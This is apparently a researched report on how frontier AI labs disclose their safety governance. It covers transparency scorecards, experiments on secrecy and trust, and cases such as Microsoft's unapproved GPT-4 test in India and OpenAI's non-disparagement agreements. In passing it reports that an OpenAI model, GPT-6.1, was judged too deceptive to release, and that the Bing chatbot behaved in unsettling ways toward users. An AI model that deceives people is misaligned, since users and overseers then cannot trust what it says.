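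The larger companies showed little sign of trying to stand out. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46 out of 100. Under the theory, the best of them would publish more to distinguish themselves from the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

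Three companies that sell mainly to other businesses did disclose more. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Their customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have reason to demand information about it. This fits the theory, since unraveling requires an audience that wants the facts and acts on them. But Amazon's model business also serves mainly companies, and it scored 39. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, attributes the differences in scores mostly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

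In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20 percent. They calculated that a company would score 75 percent if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each governance criterion. That 55-point gap was the widest of the four areas they assessed. The gap for risk analysis was only 22 points, because no company had done very well in that area.

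The gap is evidence against the idea that labs stay silent about governance mainly because disclosure is harmful to them. If publishing these arrangements did serious harm, competitors would presumably not have published them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company gets the same low score for lacking a risk officer as for having one and not mentioning it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion and three other companies scored 25 percent. The remaining eight may have had no such executive or may not have disclosed one.

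Many companies disclose only vaguely. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The Harvard experiment did not allow vague reports, but Jin and colleagues cite one by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which senders with middling information sometimes sent vague messages and receivers misjudged what they meant. A vague framework may work the same way, letting a company appear open while giving readers little to hold it to.

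### Do the better labs answer questions?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index is a rough test of whether better companies disclose more. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on public evidence and on the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four companies that did not respond to the survey.

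| Company | Answered the survey? | Governance grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C- | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores, as unraveling predicts. But the grading partly produces that pattern, because answering the survey is one of the 37 things the experts graded and the answers gave them evidence they could not get elsewhere. Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 of a grade point.

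The governance grades are also only a rough measure of who controls releases, because only one of the four items behind them concerns a company's structure and mandate. The other three concern whistleblowing. Panel members may also have had their own views about the companies. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's criticism of OpenAI.

In its comments on individual companies, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power OpenAI has publicly disclosed. For Google DeepMind, it says outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent. OpenAI's disclosure gave critics a specific arrangement to attack, while Google DeepMind was criticized only for being unclear about its arrangements. The two companies' governance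 grades differ by a third of a grade, and whistleblowing may explain even that difference. If expert graders penalize silence about a veto only slightly more than an admitted weakness, a lab with a weak veto has little reason to disclose it.

### Is disclosure rising?

Companies' average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes to the index. The researchers set stricter standards, kept only nine of the 100 items exactly as they were, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse, and some withheld facts they had previously published. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. The governance items were mostly new, so they don't yet show a trend.

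Cooperation with the scorecards isn't growing either. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which produces the index, 74 percent of the companies the center approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Five out of eight companies responded to the AI Safety Index in December 2025, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed as a win for transparency. Seven months later, five out of nine did.

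Safety frameworks are the main exception. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller ones as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the improvement is hard to count as voluntary. Fuller frameworks also don't always contain stronger commitments. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Stelling and colleagues report that companies often revise a framework without listing or justifying the changes, so readers can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

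Much of the most useful information about governance at OpenAI and Anthropic also came out under some compulsion, through court testimony, the California Attorney General's memorandum and securities law. If unraveling were working well, the companies would have published most of it earlier to impress the public.

### Do low scorers pay a price?

Unraveling depends on a penalty for silence, and there is little evidence that the penalty is large. None of the three scorecards measures whether companies with poor scores lose customers, staff or investment. Of the six companies in every edition of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023, when the index began, and the two least transparent by 2025. They may have lost some goodwill, but evidently not enough to make them become more transparent again.

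Public criticism is the clearest consequence of withholding information so far. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned whether Google was keeping its public commitments when it was late to publish the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model. Google had promised to publish, so people knew what was missing and when it was due. A lab that has never promised to name its safety committee doesn't face the same risk.

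The rewards for cooperating with a scorecard are also uneven. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and got a D-. Engaging with the transparency index helped companies more. After seeing their draft scores, they clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A company that feared a low score would therefore have good reason to take part. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score, because Wan and colleagues left them out of the ranking.

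## Does secrecy lower public trust, and does disclosure raise it?

Staying silent does a lab little harm if the public doesn't think worse of it afterwards. The Harvard experiment with secret numbers measured what people guessed about a hidden fact. Psychologists have also tested whether people trust someone less for hiding a fact, and other researchers have tested whether governments gain trust when they publish more. People tend to mistrust someone who refuses to answer a direct question, but they often don't notice when information is simply missing. Disclosure has had weaker effects on trust and has sometimes lowered it.

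### People who refuse to answer

*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge someone who withholds personal information. In one, participants chose which of two people they would rather date after reading each person's answers to a questionnaire about five kinds of bad behavior, including theft, insurance fraud and not telling a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One person answered all five questions, while the other gave the same answers to three and ticked "Choose not to answer" for the other two.

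Almost 80 percent of participants preferred a candidate who answered every question to one who held back, according to Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information*. When the first candidate admitted to doing all five things "frequently", the worst answer available, 64 percent still preferred that candidate, even though the one who held back could not have been any worse.

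Participants also judged people less favorably for hiding good behavior, such as giving blood. They viewed a candidate somewhat more favorably when a computer glitch had deleted the answers than when the candidate had withheld them, but they still preferred a candidate with no missing answers. The penalty therefore seems to come partly from the missing answers and partly from the choice to withhold them.

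In another experiment, participants chose between two job applicants. One had admitted that their lowest exam grade was an F, and the other had declined to say. Eighty-nine percent would have hired the applicant with the F. John told the Harvard Gazette, in *Research gives edge to fessing up*, that participants guessed the silent applicant's lowest grade was significantly better than an F but still found that applicant less trustworthy.

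This penalty differs from the one in the theory of unraveling, where silence hurts because people infer a bad fact. John's participants inferred a fairly good fact and distrusted the person anyway. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, say these participants assumed the worst, but that doesn't match John's account of the grades. If people judge companies the same way, a lab with decent safety governance could lose trust by refusing to describe it, even among people who guess correctly that it has nothing terrible to hide.

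The researchers also tested whether people would act on their distrust when money was at stake. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Players sent significantly less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions.

Admitting a fault doesn't always increase trust, though. In the experiment in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, people decided whether to trust a partner with money, and some first learned how the partner had behaved in an earlier game. They were no more likely to trust a partner who admitted to having been mean than one who revealed nothing. The fault was closely related to the decision, since someone who had been mean with money might well be mean again. The personal questions in John's trust game had less to do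 with how the partner would play. A lab that admits its chief executive can overrule the safety staff is more like the mean partner, because the admission bears directly on whether to rely on the lab.

People also fail to anticipate how refusing to answer can hurt them. John and her colleagues asked some participants to imagine applying for a job they really wanted and being asked about drug use. About 70 percent preferred not to answer. Participants who played the employer preferred applicants who admitted using drugs to those who refused to answer. John conjectured that people learn to hide things because they see how others react to an embarrassing admission but never see the trust they lose by saying nothing. Executives may make the same mistake. They will notice a hostile article about a rule they published, but may never hear from readers who thought less of them for keeping a rule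 secret.

### From people to companies

John's subjects were individuals, and people may expect less openness from a company than from someone they might date. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) contrasts her results with those of Michael Luca, who helped run the experiment with secret numbers, and concludes that people give businesses the benefit of the doubt.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because John's candidates visibly declined to answer, while a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene grade gives no sign that anything is missing. Luca and his colleagues also didn't measure trust in the person hiding the number. John's participants were generous when guessing the hidden grade, but not when judging the character of the person hiding it.

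Sah and Read came closer to a commercial setting by testing how people judge doctors who advertise online. They showed 493 people a doctor's patient ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, with one of the five ratings missing. Participants who read that the researchers had removed it at random estimated it at 77.0 on average. The average estimate was 75.9 among those who read that the doctor "did not provide" it, and 70.4 among those who read that the doctor "refused to provide" it. The gap between the first two figures could easily be chance. Only participants who read "refused" thought less of the doctor's competence, credibility and integrity. In both of the last two cases the doctor had chosen to withhold the rating, so the wording mattered mainly because it drew attention to that choice.

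In a larger experiment with 1,104 people, Sah and Read calculated the break-even trustworthiness rating, above which a doctor would benefit from publishing the number. Participants saw a doctor's profile and said how likely they were to choose that doctor. Ratings in the doctor's region ran from 51 to 99. When a doctor's rating was below the break-even point, participants were more likely to choose the doctor if the rating was hidden.

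| What the profile showed | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| No row for trustworthiness | 86.6 |
| A row with a blank space | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64.3 |

A doctor with a rating of 80 would do better to leave the rating off the profile than to publish it, but publishing would be better than having the profile say that the doctor "did not provide" it. The worst doctors did better even when they openly refused. Participants put their chance of choosing a doctor with a rating of 52 at about 35 out of 100, compared with 49 for a doctor who had refused to give a rating.

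Asking people to think about the doctor's motives made them only a little more suspicious. In another experiment, 709 participants wrote down why they thought a rating was missing, and 86 percent gave at least one reason that involved a deliberate choice. Only one participant concluded that the doctor probably had the lowest possible rating.

Doctors stopped benefiting from withholding unfavorable information only when people could compare them side by side. Sah and Read gave 117 students profiles of four doctors, one of whom had a low trustworthiness rating and a strong conflict of interest. Students' average likelihood of choosing this doctor was 48 out of 100 when the profile said the doctor had "declined to disclose" both facts, and 45 when it disclosed them. The difference was not significant.

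Like the profile with no row, most governance facts that labs withhold go unnoticed, because few people know to look for them. A journalist who asks for the fact and reports that the lab wouldn't answer turns the omission into a refusal, as happened with the members of DeepMind's ethics board. Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index also show labs side by side, but only to the people who read them. If labs respond to these incentives, they will be slow to volunteer a fact but may release it once critics start asking. John similarly advised job applicants that, at least in the short run, it is better not to bring up drugs if the interviewer hasn't asked about them, because the interviewer won't notice the omission.

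### Black boxes on the page

A lab can also publish a document with parts blacked out, so readers can see that it is withholding something. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) tested how redactions affect belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had ignited, but conspiracy theorists believe that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down with a missile and that the government is hiding it.

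All 2,524 participants in the first study read a balanced summary of the dispute. Some then read three government documents that supported the official explanation. Others read the same text with black boxes added over blank space to make the documents look redacted. A control group read recipes. The researchers then measured belief in the conspiracy on a scale from 1 to 6.

The control group averaged 2.60, readers of the clean documents 2.32 and readers of the redacted ones 2.52. The redactions therefore removed most of the benefit of publishing the documents, although the two versions differed by only 0.15 standard deviations. A second study also found that the redacted version left readers more suspicious than the clean one. This did not seem to be because the redactions were unexplained.

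Readers of the redacted documents were no more suspicious than people who had read recipes, so a redacted release was at least no worse than releasing nothing. An AI lab might see a larger effect in either direction, because people have more reason to care about a current safety decision than about an accident in 1996. If OpenAI published its reasons for a major deployment with heavy redactions, and readers reacted as Nyhan's participants did, the release would reassure them much less than OpenAI had hoped.

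### When secrecy impresses people

Secrecy can also make information seem better than it is. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging the quality of foreign policy information.

In the first experiment in *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans played the role of State Department advisers. They received one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of four foreign politicians, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the United States should support the politician's campaign. The average rating was 2.53 when the researchers called the unfavorable fact secret and 3.01 when they called the favorable one secret. In another experiment, 56 students read two policy papers about a sale of military aircraft. They gave the National Security Council's paper an average of 8 points out of 11 if they thought it had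 once been secret, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public.

*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' article in The New York Times, reports another result that is more relevant to oversight. Participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the council had used it to make decisions. They judged the council's actions as wiser if they believed the memo had been secret.

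These findings seem to contradict John's, but nobody had refused to tell these participants anything, and they could read the formerly secret documents. People also expect governments to have good reasons for keeping secrets about foreign policy. The heuristic probably doesn't help a lab that won't name its committee members, but it might help one that cites confidential test results to justify releasing a model, since people may assume that secret evidence is good evidence. It may also make leaks, such as the one about the Q* letter, more persuasive.

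Attitudes to secrecy depend on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which people generally disliked secret talks but found them more acceptable when they involved sensitive information or made an agreement more likely. They found secrecy to avoid criticism at home less acceptable. Partial secrecy can also increase support for a policy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that comments from unnamed officials can make the public more favorable to military action because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. An anonymous remark from inside a lab that its safety process "worked" might reassure people in the same way, even though it would give them nothing they could check.

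### When governments publish more

Experiments give little support to what advocates of open government have long expected, that citizens will trust institutions more once they can see how those institutions work.

An experiment on local government is the closest parallel to publishing how a lab reached a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, compared people who saw a council's full minutes, people who saw a restricted version and people who saw none. Those who saw more were more negative about the council. Minutes record disagreements, compromises and weak arguments, which may have disappointed readers who expected a more orderly process.

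*A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports similar sets of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, covering openness about how a government reached a decision, what its policy was and what the policy achieved. Openness had only a subdued effect on trust in both countries. The effect was sometimes negative, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attribute the difference to national culture, although the two countries differ in too many ways to be sure of the cause. They also list Jenny de Fine Licht's 2011 research on open decision-making among the studies that had found limited benefits at best.

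One possible explanation is that people like having the right to see information more than they like the information itself. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this by telling American adults about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets citizens request government records, or about the government's open data. Being told about the act either made no difference to their trust in government agencies or slightly reduced it. The reminder may have suggested to some people that agencies need a law to make them open.

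These experiments mostly measured immediate reactions. They could not show whether years of openness would change how an institution behaves, or whether people would trust it more as a result.

### Candor about bad news

Health authorities faced a similar choice during the pandemic, when they decided how much to say about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested different messages on more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans (Aarhus University, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*). Some participants read vague reassurance, while others read clear statements about a vaccine's good or bad features.

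Clear statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which an authority might use to protect vaccination rates, did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The results seem to conflict with those from the council minutes, since bad news raised trust in the health authorities while greater openness lowered trust in the council. This may be because the disclosures were about different things. The health authorities admitted a product's faults against their own apparent interest, which gave people a reason to think them honest. The minutes showed the council's own work, so readers could have thought the council honest for publishing them and still have thought less of how it did its job.

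AI labs disclose facts about both their models and their own governance. When Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 was too deceptive to release, she admitted a fault in a product. The vaccine results suggest this could have increased trust in OpenAI even as it put people off the model. Disclosing that the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group is less likely to increase trust, because it exposes a possible fault in the company itself. This may be one reason labs are more willing to explain a model's failings than to explain who makes safety decisions.

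### People who already have an opinion

In *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014) tested whether openness works differently on people who already distrust the government. According to Esade's *Transparency and Trust in Government*, participants visited one of three versions of a government website. One version gave only general information, another gave late and confusing information about results, and the third gave prompt and clear information about results. All the news was fairly good. The differences between the versions had no overall effect on trust.

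Opinions of the organization's competence did change among some people, mainly those who trusted the government and knew little about the issue. Opinions of its benevolence (whether it cares about citizens) changed mainly among people who knew little and distrusted the government. Well-informed people barely changed their opinions on either. Few people know much about safety governance at AI labs, so disclosure could still affect what the public thinks. But the specialists most likely to read a committee's charter have probably already made up their minds about the lab.

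Nyhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that redactions raised suspicion about equally whether or not people were prone to conspiracy theories. The two studies measured different attitudes. Nyhan's team sorted participants partly by whether they agreed that a small secret group runs the world, and someone can reject that idea but still distrust a particular government. Distrust of the specific source probably matters more than a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, as it did in the experiments on denying rumors.

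Distrustful people may also want clearer information more than extra information. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of this group felt key information was missing, but 91 percent blamed communication they couldn't understand. People can be wrong about why they hold an opinion, and some may have been skeptical beforehand. Still, the answers suggest that a lab would gain little trust by publishing its governance terms in a long legal filing without a plain summary.

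### What Americans want from AI companies

Opinion polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans don't want to leave AI safety to the companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favored immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favored a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards could be put in place. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

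These answers are about policy, so they are only indirect evidence about trust. People can trust an airline and still want the government to inspect its planes. Some people who support a pause may mainly object to data centers. But the public wants independent standards by such a large margin that a lab's own description of its safety process is unlikely to satisfy people, however open it is.

None of the experiments described here involved an AI company, so their results may not carry over. In a direct test, all participants would read about the same decision to release a model, but the information about who made that decision would vary. Some would be told nothing about it, some that the lab had refused to say, and others that an independent committee had a strong or weak veto. The experiment with council minutes is the closest substitute, and it suggests that a lab shouldn't expect to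 gain trust by showing how it reaches decisions.

### Well-placed trust

Much of this research treats more trust as a good result. The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected that aim in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. She argued that people should want well-placed trust, trusting those who are trustworthy and not trusting those who aren't. On this view, disclosure can succeed by lowering trust in a lab that doesn't deserve it.

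Disclosure can lower public trust while making it more accurate. Suppose five of ten labs deserve trust. Before the labs disclose anything, the public trusts eight of them, including all five that deserve it. Afterwards it trusts only four, all of them deserving. A poll would show that trust had halved, but the public is now wrong about one lab instead of three.

Sah and Read's results show this kind of improvement. When participants could see a doctor's trustworthiness rating, each extra point raised their likelihood of choosing the doctor by 0.84 points on average. Without the rating, they could not tell good doctors from bad. By Sah and Read's formula, a doctor whose rating of 52 was missing would do about as well as one who published a rating of 87. With disclosure, the worst doctors would lose patients and the best would benefit, so its average effect on trust is a poor measure of whether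 it helped anyone choose well.

O'Neill warned that transparency can end secrecy without ending deception, and that people need information they can understand and check. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues count her among the skeptics who expect more openness to cause uncertainty and confusion. Her argument therefore doesn't justify every fall in trust. If readers of council minutes mistook healthy disagreement for incompetence, they trusted a good council too little. Higher trust can also be a mistake, as when people think better of a decision just because the evidence for it was secret.

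By O'Neill's standard, trust in an AI lab should rise or fall with the quality of its safety governance. According to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group. Readers who rely less on the group's independence after learning this are placing their trust better, even though they trust OpenAI less.

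## What can outside overseers not do when governance is secret?

Most people will never read the charter of a lab's safety committee, so whether they trust the right labs depends largely on overseers who check the labs for them: regulators, courts and attorneys general, employees who raise concerns, and journalists and researchers. Each needs different facts about a lab's governance.

### What each overseer needs to know

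Regulators need the text of a lab's rules and a record of whether the lab followed them. Suppose a lab has an internal rule that a committee must approve any test on members of the public. A regulator who has never seen the rule could learn about an unapproved test and not realize that the lab had broken its own rule. Vague rules, such as a promise only to "consider" a pause, cause much the same problem.

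Courts and attorneys general can force people to answer questions, but they have to know what to ask. Courts also depend on somebody to sue, and people won't sue a lab for skipping a safety review if they don't know the review was required. Most of the evidence about Sam Altman's dismissal came out at least two years later, in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit about something else.

Even sworn testimony left basic facts in dispute. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati, like the former director Tasha McCauley, said in her deposition that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed a safety board's review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept a skipped review even if the model turned out to be safe. But Piedmont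 Exedra reported that he was answering questions about facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove. A public, dated list of the models that had passed review would have made much of this argument unnecessary.

Employees are often the first to notice a broken rule. They need to know which body hears complaints, who sits on it and whether it is independent of the people the complaint is about. Someone at OpenAI who thinks a launch is dangerous would want to reach the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop it. A hotline run by the executives who approved the launch would be much less useful.

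Journalists and outside researchers can't compel anyone to talk, so they need names, dates and decisions they can check without the lab's help. Without these details, they often have only an allegation and a denial. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

### The GPT-4 test in India

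Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that models reaching them needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment".

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine on users in India. By the end of November, some of them were complaining about its behavior on a public Microsoft forum, according to Futurism. People reading the complaints had no way to tell that the test involved an early version of GPT-4, or that the safety board had not approved it.

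Some people at OpenAI did know, or strongly suspected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, told a New York Times reporter (Roose, 2024) he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman. *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the New Yorker's 2026 account of how she found out. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefings.

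The public had a chance to learn about the test in February 2023, when the chatbot launched widely and became notorious for its unsettling conversations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the Indian complaints. Microsoft replied that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. The reply may well describe how the project began, but it suggested that the Indian users had complained about older technology, and it didn't mention the missing review.

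Kokotajlo made his allegation public in June 2024, about a year and a half after the test. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied it, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The copy of Roose's article in the NZ Herald still has only this denial. Microsoft reversed its position after the article came out. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that included results from an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said it had approved them later. OpenAI's statement for the article defended its safety record in general terms.

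The first denial damaged the credibility of a true claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. The newsletter called the charges thin, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, in which case even Microsoft's own spokesman couldn't readily find out whether a safety review had taken place.

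Microsoft has confirmed the central facts, but it is still not clear who authorized the test, when the later approval came or whether the breach had any consequences for the people responsible. Shaw also did not say that anyone had broken a rule. Microsoft could argue that a small trial in one country was not a "first release", and outsiders can't judge that argument without the thresholds and definitions the two companies agreed on. If the companies had published those rules and the date of each approval, a reporter could have compared them with the forum complaints in early 2023.

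The test seems to have done little harm, but it matters because of how the check failed. The people who could see the chatbot misbehaving didn't know the approval was missing, and the directors who could have demanded an explanation depended on Altman to tell them. Publishing the rules would not have solved everything. If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board knew about the test in time to object to the wider release and chose not to.

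### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Kokotajlo was free to criticize OpenAI partly because he had refused to sign its standard exit papers when he resigned in April 2024. A non-disparagement clause in the papers barred departing employees from saying anything negative about the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo told Roose that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

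The news site Vox exposed the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It promised to remove the clause from its paperwork and release former employees from it. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. The Information reported that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate.

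Some former employees were not allowed to say that they had signed agreements not to criticize the company they had left. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, wrote that the company's email released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He had to ask permission before telling anyone that he was free to criticize OpenAI. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, collects several statements, including his.

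This secrecy misled outsiders trying to judge OpenAI. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, had wondered why so few former employees spoke up when the board dismissed Altman, and had attributed their silence mostly to social pressure. Many people would take such silence to mean that former staff had little to complain about. Outsiders could not judge how far to discount it without knowing that the company had made silence a condition of keeping equity.

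It is harder to say how much criticism the clause prevented. Beth Barnes, who signed it and later founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said the financial threat had never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside a lab. The non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a lab becoming less willing to work with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. OpenAI's 2024 policy change therefore made it safer to express a negative opinion of the company, but did much less for someone who wanted to disclose that a committee had been bypassed.

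### The open letter of 2024

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), six of them anonymously. The letter argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their models but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could inform both, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

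The signatories asked labs to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. A culture in which staff may criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

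The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He warned that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into discussions about launches even though they knew her objections might delay them. Mowshowitz thought the principle went too far but that Achiam had exaggerated it.

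The letter's text supports Mowshowitz on the second point. The signatories accepted that, once a lab has an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. Labs could therefore have made most public disclosures unnecessary by building a process their staff trusted. To trust it, employees would need to know who receives a complaint and what happens next. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, said an employee who discovered a broken commitment had "no one to turn to but the company itself".

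Another signatory, William Saunders, made the argument to the US Senate that September. Saunders (2024) testified that he had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would make responsible decisions about advanced AI by itself. He supported creating an independent oversight body and making transparency mandatory.

### Which labs publish their whistleblowing policies?

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for labs to release these policies. Anthropic later published one for reports that it has broken its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. As of June 2026, AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive.

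| Company | Is the policy public? | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Covers which violations to report, how to report them and how the company investigates; promises confidentiality and no retaliation |
| Anthropic | In part | Covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| xAI | No | The company said in 2025 that it had a non-public policy |
| Google DeepMind | No | AIWI found only minimal disclosure |
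| Meta | No | AIWI found only minimal disclosure |
| Mistral | No | AIWI found only minimal disclosure |
| Z.ai | No answer | The company declined to answer a 2025 survey question about it |

The details of OpenAI's policy come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and the answers from xAI and Z.ai come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Information has since reported on a new OpenAI policy that follows similar steps by Anthropic.

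Because OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, critics could find its weak points. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the policy gave few specific guarantees, even though OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and they could lose valuable future payouts. Complaints also went through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI in any resulting dispute. An employee who knows this can decide to consult an outside lawyer first. Google DeepMind's system may be better or worse, but prospective employees can't compare the two before they accept a job.

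A written policy doesn't show whether a lab's internal complaint channel works. None of the six labs rated by AIWI publishes outcomes, such as how many complaints it received and how many it upheld. The SEC's experience suggests that internal channels matter a great deal. About three-quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organizations, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their policies. The share may be different among all whistleblowers, because the awards go only to people whose reports led to successful enforcement.

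Outsiders can tell little from a policy alone, as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in the fall of 2026 shows. The three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both descriptions could fit the same conduct, since an employee may have to share sensitive details to explain a danger. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to know who made the decision, which rule the employees had broken and whether anyone independent had reviewed the case.

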